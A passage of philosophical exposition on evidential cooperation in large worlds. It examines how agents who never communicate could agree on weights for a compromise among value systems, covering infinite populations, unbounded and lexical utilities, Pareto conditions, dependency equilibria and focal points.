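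Pivato's restriction to finite swaps is necessary for strong Pareto. Suppose that Zoe and everyone to her right have a utility of 1, and everyone to her left has 0. Now suppose each agent takes on the utility of her neighbour on the right. The agent just to Zoe's left rises from 0 to 1 and nobody else changes, so the result is better by strong Pareto. But this change only reassigns the same utilities among the agents, so a group that was indifferent to every reassignment would have to find the two outcomes equally good.

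### Counting value systems instead of individuals

A natural solution is to treat value systems as the parties. Suppose infinitely many agents fall into finitely many types, and agents of the same type share a utility function. Harsanyi's original theorem then applies to the types, so the group's utility is a weighted sum with one term per type, and all the weights can be positive real numbers.

Individual agents can also act on these weights. A new work of art benefits every art lover in the universe equally, because they all care about art wherever it is. If art and forests have equal weights and an agent can make either 3 units of art or 4 units of forest, she should make forest. She doesn't need to know how much of either the universe already contains.

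Total utility may be infinite, but we can measure utility per agent instead. If we divide Treutlein's formula by *n* − 1 and let *n* grow, the term for what an agent does for herself disappears, leaving the average she expects from other agents, given how likely she thinks each type is. The local weight λ(*t*)*p*(*t*′|*t*) that an agent of type *t*′ gives to type *t* doesn't contain *n*, so it stays the same.

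This solution works only if agents share goals. If infinitely many patients each want only their own cure, each has a different utility function and counts as a separate type, so there are still infinitely many parties.

The Pareto condition also doesn't determine how much each type should count. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey note that it doesn't require weighting types by their frequency, though that seems natural, whether the group is finite or infinite. A bargaining rule can make the weights depend on frequency. Treutlein's version of the Nash solution, for example, raises each type's gain to the power of its prior probability, so a type's weight is that probability divided by its gain.

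In an infinite universe, frequencies depend on the order in which we count. If there are infinitely many art lovers and infinitely many forest lovers, we can list them all by alternating between the two groups, so that half the agents on the list love art. We can also list them all with two art lovers for every forest lover, so that two thirds love art.

Distance provides a more natural order. An agent can count everyone within a given radius of her planet and let the radius grow. In flat space with a roughly even spread of agents, large balls around two different planets have nearly all their inhabitants in common. Agents who start from different planets will therefore find the same frequencies, provided that the frequencies converge. This is an advantage over shrinking weights, for which the starting point always matters.

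But there may be no suitable distance between the separate universes that some theories imply. In eternal inflation, different ways of cutting off the count give different frequencies. Cosmologists call this the measure problem. Modal realism, the view that every possible world exists, is even harder to combine with the proposal. Oesterheld notes that if modal realism is true, everything happens somewhere regardless of what anyone does, so no action seems better than another.

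Agents may do better to use probabilities instead of counting. Suppose they think each agent's type is determined independently with the same probabilities, like rolls of the same die. By the law of large numbers, any list made without looking at the types will then almost certainly have long-run frequencies that match these probabilities. The list with two art lovers for every forest lover could differ only because we looked at the types when ordering it. This seems the best defence of frequency weights, since the agents need only the probabilities and not an order. They still have to agree on the probabilities, though, and their own values may lead them to different estimates.

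### Parties with zero weight

Under frequency weights, a single art lover has zero weight, but this does not harm her. The compromise gives weight to art, so it serves her values just as well as every other art lover's.

The same is roughly true if values vary continuously. Suppose a fraction *x* of each agent's concern goes to art and the rest to forests, with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent for whom *x* is exactly 0.7 belongs to a type with a frequency of zero. But 2 percent of all agents have an *x* between 0.69 and 0.71, and they want almost the same things. An integral like Zhou's includes all these agents, and in this case it gives art and forests equal weight. Treutlein suggests that we could also divide such a continuum into finitely many types and approximately recover his model.

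An agent with unusual values has less protection. Suppose only agents numbered 10, 100, 1,000 and so on care about bells, and they care about nothing else. There are infinitely many of them, but their frequency is zero. If they strongly prefer one option and everyone else is indifferent, the group is indifferent, which semi-strong Pareto allows. Under the compromise, the bell lovers could even have to spend all their resources on art and forests and get no bells in return.

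Treutlein's version of the Nash solution also does little for parties with a prior probability of zero, because their gains have an exponent of zero and drop out of the product. A separate participation constraint would protect these parties from a loss but give them no share of the gains.

The other types lose nothing per agent under such a constraint, because the bell lovers are so rare that they can keep all their resources without changing any average. Even if agents number 11, 101, 1,001 and so on also made bells, giving the bell lovers infinitely many helpers, the frequency-weighted sum would stay the same. Agents who maximize only that sum therefore have no reason to help, but an infinitesimal weight for bells would give them one by breaking the tie.

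Ignoring rare types is harmless to the others only if the rare types together make up a small share of the population. If no two agents have the same or similar goals, each type has a frequency of zero, but together the types make up the whole population. The group must then choose among unequal, zero and infinitesimal weights for types, as it did for individuals.

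## Unbounded and lexically ordered utilities

A weighted sum causes problems even with only two parties if one of them has unbounded utility. Suppose Alice's utility is the number of extra happy years that people live. Every outcome has a finite utility for her, but there is always a better one, so her utility is unbounded. Lexically ordered preferences cause a different problem, as with someone who cares about art only when two options involve equal suffering. No single number can represent her preferences, so an ordinary weighted sum can't include them.

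### A party with no upper limit

Oesterheld notes that range normalization is impossible for a party like Alice because her utilities have no upper limit. Replacing *u* with *u*/(*u* + 1) would keep her utilities below 1, but it would change her preferences. She prefers a 60 percent chance of 2 years to 1 year for certain, since the gamble has an expected utility of 1.2 and the certain year has a utility of 1. On the new scale, the gamble is worth 0.4 and the certain year 0.5, so she would prefer the certain year.

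Alice's possible stakes can also outweigh everyone else's. Suppose Bob's utility runs from 0 to 1, and Alice has only a millionth of his weight. An option that gives her two million years outweighs any possible loss to Bob. So does a one-in-a-billion chance of two quadrillion years. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call preferences like Alice's reckless. A reckless person would trade any certain payoff for any positive chance, however small, of a large enough finite payoff. A group that gives Alice any positive weight must also be reckless about payoffs to her.

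Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, discusses a case from Nick Bostrom that shows a strange consequence of unbounded utility. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to help quadrillions of orphans in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if Pascal's utility is unbounded, the stranger can promise to help more and more orphans until paying has higher expected utility than refusing.

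High stakes can be good for Bob, however. Suppose that he and Alice each control half of a large number of worlds, and that each world has one unit of a resource. The resource usually gives 1 unit of utility to whoever receives it, but in one world in a thousand it could give Alice 10,000. Acting alone, Alice averages about 5.5 per world and Bob 0.5. If they instead maximize a weighted sum in which her weight is a tenth of his, she gets the resource in all the rare worlds and he gets it in all the ordinary ones. She then averages 10 and he averages 0.999. Oesterheld suggests a similar rule of thumb of favouring the value systems with the most at stake in each decision.

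The exchange fails if every world offers Alice gambles with no limit on their expected value. Any positive weight on her utility, however small, then leaves nothing for Bob. The weighted sum has no maximum, because a better gamble is always available. Acceptable weights may not exist, since the earlier guarantee assumed a bounded feasible set.

### Infinite and undefined sums

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. If this happens on flip *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. If Alice plays for 2ⁿ happy years instead, she has a 1/2 chance of 2 years, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to her expected utility, so the total is infinite, although she is certain to win a finite number of years. We can build such a game from any utility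 function that is unbounded above by choosing prizes that are each at least twice as good as the last.

Suppose Alice plays this game under two options, and Bob gets his best outcome under one and his worst under the other. Strong Pareto requires the group to prefer the option better for Bob. But the expected weighted sum is infinite for both, so it doesn't distinguish between them. We can fix this by comparing the weighted sums for each result of the coin flips, since the sum is always higher under the option better for Bob.

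This repair doesn't always work. Suppose Bob's utility is unbounded below and he loses 2ⁿ units in a game with a separate coin. Alice's expected gain and Bob's expected loss are both infinite, so the expected sum is undefined. If they used the same coin and had equal weights, her gain and his loss would cancel in every outcome and the expected sum would be 0. We could not find this sum by calculating each party's expected utility first, as Harsanyi's formula requires.

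Alice's preferences about the game also violate continuity. She prefers playing it to ten certain years, and prefers ten years to nothing. But any chance of playing has infinite expected utility, so no mixture of the game and nothing is exactly as good as ten years. Kosonen uses this argument to show that the vNM axioms require bounded utilities if lotteries can have infinitely many prizes. If each lottery has only finitely many prizes, unbounded utilities satisfy all the axioms and Harsanyi's theorem still applies. But excluding infinite lotteries is hard to justify. The forum post *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* argues that nobody should be certain of any particular limit on how long their actions will matter.

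The post also adapts a money pump from a 2021 paper by Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. A genie offers to tell Alice how her game will turn out. Whatever number she hears will be finite, so she will pay $100 to swap her result for a new game. But if she always swaps, she ends up with a new game minus $100, which is worse than the game she started with. If she foresees this, she will pay the genie $50 to keep quiet.

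Being updateless doesn't fully solve Alice's problem. If she chooses a policy before hearing the result, swapping whenever it is below 1,000 years is better than swapping whenever it is below 100. Raising the threshold further is always an improvement, but always swapping is worse than never swapping, so she has no best policy.

### Capping utilities

The group could avoid infinite sums by counting total utility only up to some limit, such as 100. Suppose a choice affects only Alice, who can have either 100 years for certain or a gamble with a 50% chance of 300 years and a 50% chance of none. She prefers the gamble, which is worth 150 to her, but the group values it at 50 and the certain years at 100, so the group violates ex ante Pareto. Kosonen points out that such cases always exist if an individual's utility is unbounded and the group's is bounded.

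The group does not respect Pareto even approximately, in Nascimento's sense. Alice would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of 101 million years to 100 certain years, but the group values that chance at 0.0001 and the certain years at 100. The violation can be as close as we like to 100, the group's whole range of utilities. If Alice's own utility had a maximum, the violation would be smaller. For choices that affect only her, the largest violation, as a share of the group's range, would equal the share of her range that the cap cuts off. With a cap at 90 percent of her maximum, the largest violation would be a tenth of the group's range.

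A limit on the total can violate Pareto even if Alice's own preferences have a similar limit. Suppose she values *t* years at *t*/(*t* + 1), which never reaches 1, and the group applies the same formula to the sum of everyone's years. Alice has 2 years, but she can instead accept a coin toss that gives her 8 on heads and 1 on tails. If nobody else exists, she and the group both value the toss at 0.69 and her current position at 0.67, so both prefer the toss.

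Now suppose, in a variation on one of Kosonen's cases, that other people will have a total of 10 years if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, whatever Alice chooses. The toss is still better for her and makes no difference to them. But the group values the toss at 0.72 and refusing it at 0.79, because Alice's possible gain comes when the total is already high.

Harsanyi's theorem requires the group to add up the parties' vNM utilities, which here means applying the formula to each person's years before adding. The sum is bounded for any fixed number of people, but not if that number could be arbitrarily large. Kosonen notes that an average of bounded utilities would stay bounded. A weighted sum over a fixed, finite list of value systems also stays bounded.

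A cap therefore respects Pareto only if it comes from the parties' own preferences. One commenter on the forum post sees bounded utilities as the obvious solution. The post's author agrees that they are rational, but replies that anyone who limits total welfare gives up the main arguments for adding it up. For traders the problem is more concrete, since a cap that Alice doesn't share makes the group reject plans that she wants and nobody opposes.

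Kosonen shows that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't prevent Pareto violations either. Suppose a hundred million people all ignore risks below one in a million. Each would accept a one-in-ten-million risk of death for a dollar. The group can't ignore the risk, because some members will almost certainly die, probably about ten. The group will therefore refuse an offer that every member wants to accept.

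Dropping expected utility theory doesn't remove the difficulty. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, uses a similar game to show that the Anteriority axiom from the ticket example conflicts with other central principles about what makes outcomes better. With infinitely many people, a related conflict can arise even when the stakes are bounded. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, describe two lotteries in which nobody can get more than one cake. The lotteries are equally good for everyone, although one is certain to give out more cakes than the other.

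### One value above any amount of another

Suppose Sue always prefers less suffering, and prefers more art only when the amount of suffering is the same. Such preferences are lexical, like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Unlike Alice, who would give up anything else for enough extra years, Sue would not accept more suffering for any amount of art.

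Sue's preferences violate continuity, so no vNM utility function can represent them. She would rather relieve one person's suffering than create a painting, and would rather create a painting than do nothing. But she prefers any chance of relieving the suffering, even one in a trillion, to the painting, so no probability of relieving it would make her indifferent between the two.

We can use a pair of numbers instead, the first for relief from suffering and the second for art. To compare two lotteries, we average each number and compare the second averages only if the first are equal. Sue's preferences still satisfy independence. McCarthy and colleagues give a more complicated example of someone who finds fame and love only roughly comparable but would give up any amount of money for more of either.

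Their version of Harsanyi's theorem covers all these preferences and doesn't assume completeness or continuity. It assumes independence, strong Pareto and a condition on members who can't compare two options. If one member can't compare two options and everyone else finds the first at least as good as the second, the group must not find it at least as good. This condition has no effect if everyone's preferences are complete.

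McCarthy and colleagues prove that we can then represent all the members and the group with the same kind of utilities, so that a finite group's utility is the sum of its members' utilities. These utilities can be tables of numbers. Within each row, earlier numbers take priority over later ones, and one table ranks at least as high as another only if it does so in every row. Harsanyi's result is the case where each table has a single number.

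One row is enough for someone with Sue's preferences, but the group has to choose both how much weight to give another member and which level that member's utility belongs on. Harsanyi's group did not have to choose a level.

### Relief, art and forests

Suppose that Sue makes a compromise with Fred, who has an ordinary utility function and cares only about forests. If the group puts his utility on the first level, its own utility is the pair

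(relief + *k* × forests, art).

If it puts him on the second level, its utility is

(relief, art + *k* × forests).

Here *k* is any positive number. If Fred's utility is added on the first level, Sue's concern for art only breaks ties, while if it is added on the second, everything Fred cares about only breaks ties between options that are equal on suffering. Both rules satisfy independence. They also satisfy strong Pareto, because when an option is better for one of them and no worse for the other, either the first number in the group's pair rises, or it stays the same and the second rises.

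Suppose Sue and Fred each have 10 units of a resource in separate worlds. In Sue's world, a unit can relieve 1 unit of suffering, create 1 unit of art or grow 2 units of forest. In Fred's, it can relieve 2 units of suffering, create 2 units of art or grow 1 unit of forest. The table shows the totals if *k* is 1.

| Rule | Plenty of suffering to relieve | No suffering to relieve |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | relief 10, art 0, forests 10 | art 10, forests 10 |
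| Fred on the first level | relief 20, art 0, forests 20 | art 0, forests 30 |
| Fred on the second level | relief 30, art 0, forests 0 | art 20, forests 20 |

If there is plenty of suffering to relieve, Sue and Fred both gain from putting Fred on the first level, but he gets nothing if he is on the second. If there is no suffering to relieve, both gain from putting him on the second level, but Sue gets nothing if he is on the first. Changing *k* can't make either failed compromise work, because the conflict is between levels.

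If each world has only 4 units of suffering, either rule can work. Acting alone, Sue and Fred produce 4 units of relief, 6 of art and 10 of forest. With Fred on the second level and a *k* of 1, they produce 8 of relief, 16 of art and 12 of forest. With Fred on the first level and a *k* of 0.4, they produce 8 of relief, no art and 20 of forest. Sue loses all her art in the second case but still gains overall, because doubling the relief matters more to her than any amount of art.

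For the same reason, Sue would accept a rule that puts Fred on the first level if she had to choose before knowing which column of the table applied. With *k* at 1, that rule doubles her expected relief if there is any chance of the first column, and Fred gains in both columns. If Fred is on the second level, he gains on average only if the first column has a probability below one half.

Oesterheld proposes leaving out the lower levels of lexical preferences. He argues that under uncertainty, someone with such preferences will usually act as if she cared only about the highest level. Almost any decision might slightly affect the amount of suffering, so exact ties are rare. If we leave out Sue's preferences about art, she has an ordinary utility function and Harsanyi's original theorem applies.

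A group that wants a single vNM utility function must give art no weight of its own if it accepts semi-strong Pareto. Suppose the group gave art some positive weight. We could then find a chance of relief so small that the group preferred a painting to it. Sue would prefer the chance of relief and Fred would be indifferent, so the group would violate semi-strong Pareto. But giving art no weight violates strong Pareto, because the group is then indifferent between options that differ only in art.

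Leaving art out makes little difference to Sue if her preferences are lexical. Even in a world that seems free of suffering, she would use her resources for a one-in-a-million chance of relieving suffering she had missed. If she would rather paint, she is willing to accept a little suffering for the sake of art, and an ordinary utility function with a high weight on suffering may describe her better.

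## Estimating the shared objective without communication

Like most agents in the earlier examples, Sue and Fred knew exactly what each other wanted. Agents who never communicate have to work out alone who their partners are, what those partners value, how much weight each should get, and whether the partners will reach the same answer. Harsanyi's theorem takes the members and their utility functions as given and does not specify the weights, so it helps little with these questions.

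### Expected compromise value

Suppose an agent has a list of value systems, an estimate of the share of her partners who hold each one, and a weight for each partner. The expected compromise value of an act is the sum, over all the value systems, of

estimated share × weight × expected effect of the act.

The effect is the change in utility for each partner who holds those values, measured on the scale for which the weights were set. We assume for now that everyone agrees on the shares, since otherwise the weights would have to reflect each type's beliefs about who exists.

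Suppose the agent thinks that 20 percent of her partners share her values, 50 percent hold a second set and 30 percent hold a third. She gives everyone a weight of 1 and can choose between two acts, X and Y.

| Act | Effect on own values (share 0.2) | Effect on second values (0.5) | Effect on third values (0.3) | Expected compromise value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.1 |
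| Y, if the last effect is equally likely to be 3 or −3 | 1 | 4 | 0 on average | 2.2 |

Y is the better act, although it does only a tenth as much for her own values. But if she can't tell whether Y would help or harm the third value system, the possible gain and loss cancel out. Tripling that value system's weight would raise Y's score from 3.1 to 4.9 if she knew that Y helped, but would leave it at 2.2 if she couldn't tell. So even at full weight, a value system doesn't affect her decision if she can't predict how her acts would affect it. Oesterheld notes this when he argues for impartial weights, which don't require an agent to put as much effort into poorly understood values as into her own.

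She might do better by researching how Y affects the third value system before acting. If she learns that Y harms it, Y's score falls to 1.3 and she can switch to X, which scores 2.0. If she learns that Y helps it, Y scores 3.1. Her expected score is then 2.55 instead of 2.2, so the research is worth up to 0.35. Research on rare values is harder to justify. If the third value system's share were below about 7 percent, and neither act affected the remaining partners, Y would score higher than X whatever she learned.

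### Who counts as a partner

The shares in the formula are calculated only among agents whose decisions correlate with hers, since she learns nothing about the others from her own choice. The correlated agents may be a tiny minority. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of agents don't correlate with us at all on this question. If that still leaves a billion who do, and our cooperation makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

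A prisoner's dilemma experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Oesterheld discusses, gives some evidence about how common such reasoning is among humans. Players defected 97 percent of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84 percent when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63 percent when they didn't know. Someone who treats her own choice as evidence about the other player's would show this pattern, because that evidence is worthless once she knows what the other player did. But the usual explanation is that people are irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that they have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life. If he is right, people who take the argument seriously don't correlate much with the average person.

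Players can benefit from cooperating even if they can't repay those who help them. In Oesterheld's "donation ladder", each player in a long line can give $5 to the next player or take $2 for herself, without knowing her own position. If the players all reason alike, a player who gives can expect that her predecessor gave too, so she expects almost $5 instead of $2. Unless the players are updateless, this breaks down if they know their positions. The first player has no predecessor and takes the $2, the second foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line.

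Partners also drop out of the sum if nothing we do can affect what they care about. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, for example, who understand superrationality very well but care only about their own species, which could not exist under our physical laws.

### Evidence about distant values

Oesterheld suggests two ways to learn what distant partners want. We can study the values of people on Earth, especially those who accept superrationality, and we can study the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution. He recommends combining the two by starting from human values and asking which ones evolution would tend to produce elsewhere. He is sure that extraterrestrials care less than we do about the Bible or the United States, and fairly confident that many of them care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, because evolution often favours helping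 others who can return the favour.

Only what people want for distant places matters here, and this can differ from what they want for their friends and neighbours. In a 2013 study that Oesterheld cites, the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as the legalization of marijuana or success against climate change. The only reliable predictor of people's support for a policy today was whether they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Expected levels of crime, poverty or technological development mattered much less. If this carried over to alien civilizations, a compromise would give a lot of weight to kind behaviour. But Oesterheld warns that such findings often fail to replicate, and that the participants may have used kindness as a stand-in for welfare.

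Surveys of likely cooperators are not much more informative. Evidential and causal decision theory usually give different answers to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, but philosophers' answers to it barely correlate with their other views. Readers of the rationalist forum LessWrong overwhelmingly give the evidential answer and are also mostly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. Oesterheld treats this as weak evidence at best because early adopters can be unrepresentative, as computer users in 1970 were of computer users today.

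Rough knowledge of someone's values might be useless if human values are fragile, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued. In his example, a mind that shared all of them except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of a single optimized experience. Oesterheld thinks this overstates the danger, since even a boring, happy world is much better than one full of suffering, though he admits that his own values may influence this judgement. He also points out that a cooperator doesn't need to match any particular group's values. If the values of evolved agents are spread fairly continuously, a guess that slightly misses one group's values will match another's, but if they form small, separate clusters, a near miss may benefit nobody. He expects some clustering on any one planet, but thinks that a large enough universe would fill many of the gaps.

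An agent can also distort the evidence in her own favour when she corrects a partner's values for ignorance. Such corrections seem reasonable because people often want what they would choose if they knew more. Oesterheld, who is concerned about the suffering of wild animals, notices that he is tempted to assume that deep ecologists would come to agree with him if they thought about it, but they could just as easily assume that he would love untouched nature if he spent more time in it. If he "corrects" their values in this way, he should expect others to do the same to his.

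The exchange is worthwhile only if the guesses are reasonably accurate. Suppose perfectly correlated agents can each give up 1 unit of utility to produce 3 for a partner, if they guess correctly what the partner wants. If a wrong guess has no effect, everyone gains as long as more than a third of the guesses are right. If a wrong guess reduces the partner's utility by 3 units, more than two thirds must be right. Each agent can also treat her own accuracy as evidence about her partners'. If she can't tell whether she is helping them, partners who use similar methods probably can't tell whether they are helping her.

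### Rules of thumb

Oesterheld points out that we can't formally describe even our own goals, so nobody will calculate expected compromise values precisely any time soon. He suggests informal rules instead. If a resource is only mildly useful to us but very valuable to another prominent value system, we should use it for that system. We should prefer projects that benefit many value systems at once. If cooperators are evenly split over an issue, nobody should spend resources on either side. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggested that charities for and against gun control should cancel out part of their budgets and give the money to a cause they both support. Before acting on any policy, we should ask whether cooperators with other values would plausibly have made the same decision.

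CLR's second post on the proposal calls such rules "cooperation heuristics" and warns that small shortcuts can leave some value systems worse off. One such shortcut is supporting a project because it is "good from the perspective of the compromise", without considering alternatives. Suppose three value systems are equally common and have equal weights. A popular project produces 3 units of value for each of the first two and reduces value for the third by 1 unit. One agent in five could instead produce 12 units for the third.

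| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone supports the popular project | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Everyone picks the act with the highest compromise value | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The popular project has a positive compromise value, but if agents stop looking once they find it, the third group ends up worse off than if nobody did anything. Its members then have no reason to take part.

People with obscure values can also go wrong in how they respond. CLR describes some who devote themselves to protecting other obscure value systems and expect everyone to be just as careful. This is another case of superrationalizing, since they are careful only because their own values are easy to overlook. Others might loyally support the popular project and trust that someone better placed will help them in return. But if even they don't look for rare opportunities, they have little reason to expect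 agents who benefit from the popular project to do so.

CLR's own proposal is deliberately simple. We would include only value systems we can observe on Earth, weight them by the number and influence of their supporters who are seriously interested in cooperating, and adjust for accidents of history. We would then look for projects that several of them favour and for tasks that we do better than other people on Earth. To avoid neglecting unfamiliar values, each person would occasionally pick a value system at random to study. If a million agents each have a 1 percent chance of studying a certain value system, about ten thousand of them will know it well enough to notice a good opportunity. This works only if they study the system they picked, even when doing so is awkward or lowers their status.

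CLR argues that ignoring values nobody on Earth holds isn't wasteful. Adding partners doesn't increase anyone's share of the gains, because each new partner also needs attention, and we are best at helping those we know. If we help only agents whose values are familiar to us, agents elsewhere will probably do the same, and some of them will be familiar with our values. This argument seems right for values that usually occur alongside others. But if agents who love forests evolve only on planets where everyone loves forests, they get nothing from this rule and have no reason to follow it.

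### Many possible agreements

Even agents who knew everything about one another's values and options would still have to settle on the same compromise. The concept of Nash equilibrium doesn't suit agents who reason evidentially. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only her own choice, so everyone acts selfishly if utilities are additively separable. But when an evidential reasoner considers a different choice, she also changes her expectations about what the others will do.

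*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* therefore uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's choices. If a choice has positive probability, the agent's expected utility conditional on making it must be at least as high as her expected utility conditional on any other choice. Since we can't condition on a choice with zero probability, the definition uses a sequence of distributions that give every choice positive probability and converge to the equilibrium, and compares the limits of the expected utilities.

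One of Treutlein's examples has two equally common types of agent. Each agent can produce 2 units of utility for every agent, or 3 units for every agent of her own type and none for the other type. Suppose there are ten other agents and all choices are perfectly correlated. An agent who cooperates expects 2 units from herself and 2 from each of the others, or 22 in total. If she acts selfishly, she expects 3 from herself and 3 from each of the five others who, on average, share her type, or 18 in total. Universal cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. With only one other agent, she would expect 4 from cooperating and 4.5 from acting selfishly, so universal cooperation would not be a dependency equilibrium.

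Many outcomes pass this test. Spohn showed that in two-player games, any outcome at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extends the result to many players who are uncertain about one another's types. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games.

To prove it, we choose a suitable set of beliefs. Suppose each player believes that if she does her part in the proposed outcome, the others will do theirs, and that if she does anything else, they will play the Nash equilibrium. Doing something else then gives her at most her Nash equilibrium utility, since by definition nothing beats her equilibrium choice when the others play theirs. The proposed outcome gives her at least that much, so she has no reason to deviate. To get these beliefs from a single distribution, we give the proposed outcome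 a probability close to 1 and the Nash equilibrium the small remainder. If a player finds herself making a choice that isn't part of the proposed outcome, she must be in the other case. (If the Nash equilibrium also leaves out some choices, we add them with an even smaller probability.)

In the circle example, the outcome is (1, 1) if both agents act selfishly. The equal-weights outcome of (1.41, 1.41) is a dependency equilibrium, but so are (1.73, 1), (1, 1.73) and every point between them on the frontier. Even (1.2, 1.2) is one, although both agents could do better. Evidential rationality therefore doesn't determine the weights or guarantee a Pareto-optimal outcome.

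What the agents should do depends entirely on their beliefs about each other. If each is convinced that the other will use equal weights if she does and be selfish otherwise, both should use equal weights. The same argument works for weights of 3 to 2. Treutlein proves that if they think their choices are independent, only Nash equilibria remain, so both should be selfish.

The definition also assumes that all players share beliefs about how their choices depend on one another. Treutlein calls this too restrictive for agents who cannot reach common beliefs by, for example, interacting repeatedly or simulating each other. He also doubts that an agent can first work out what her choice is evidence for and then choose. Her beliefs about a similar agent should depend on how that agent reasons about her, so she is already making part of her decision while she forms them.

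### Solutions that stand out

Agents who face many possible agreements might look for a focal point, or Schelling point. In the version of Platonia five with numbered letters, Oesterheld notes that exact copies could pick any five numbers, such as 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12, because the others would pick them too. Players who are merely similar should pick 1 to 5. But many focal points on Earth are conventions, such as driving on the right, and distant agents don't share any. He compares them to someone who meets a member of an unknown society in a narrow alley and doesn't know which side to pass on.

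Mathematics is a more promising source of focal points because it is the same everywhere. Treutlein points to the simple axioms of the Nash bargaining solution, and adds that the rules economists have already found are probably the ones that others find most easily. The Nash solution can also be derived in other ways. Terje Lensberg derived it in 1988 from the requirement that if some parties' utilities are fixed and the rest renegotiate, they should reach the same result as before. It also follows from a model in which the parties take turns making offers and each rejection carries a tiny chance that talks will break down. Treutlein admits that his argument is an informal judgement about what similar minds would find plausible.

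Several other rules have plausible axioms, including the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the sum of range-normalized utilities. Axioms can therefore narrow the choice, but they probably don't single out one set of weights.

A more basic problem is that agents may have no reason to choose a compromise just because it stands out. In Platonia five, a player who expects four others to use the numbers 1 to 5 has a reason to do so herself, even if her choice is no evidence about theirs. But in a compromise between agents with separable utilities, Alice has a reason to follow the Nash solution only if her doing so makes it more likely that Bob does.

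Choosing a famous rule may be weak evidence of this kind. If Alice picks the Nash solution because she read about it in a textbook, the textbook explains her choice, so her choice is little evidence about agents who have read other books. Oesterheld explains, in another context, that wet grass is no longer evidence of rain if we know a sprinkler has watered the lawn. The fact that economists on Earth discovered the rule is some evidence that others have too, but Alice had that evidence before she chose.

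CLR thinks that agents in very different circumstances may still face the same more abstract decision about which general procedure everyone should follow. This helps, but it involves a trade-off. A decision to take other agents' values into account may correlate with many agents' decisions, but it leaves the weights largely open. A decision to apply the Nash solution with selfishness as the disagreement point determines the weights, but probably correlates with far fewer agents' decisions.

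Alice and Bob may not need to agree exactly on which weights to use. We saw that if both use the Nash weights, Bob should take part only if doing so makes him at least 65 percentage points more confident that Alice will. Suppose he thinks that if she does compromise, she is equally likely to use equal weights, the Nash weights or variance normalization. He then gets 1.81 units of utility from her on average, compared with 1.92 if she is sure to use the Nash weights. He gives up 1.24 units of his own production by following the Nash solution, so his threshold rises only to about 69 points. Alice's falls from 59 points to 58. In this case, whether the other will compromise at all matters much more than which of the three rules they will use. But if Bob expects Alice to use equal weights, he can expect only 1 unit from her, which is less than he gives up, so he should decline even if he is certain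 that she will cooperate whenever he does.
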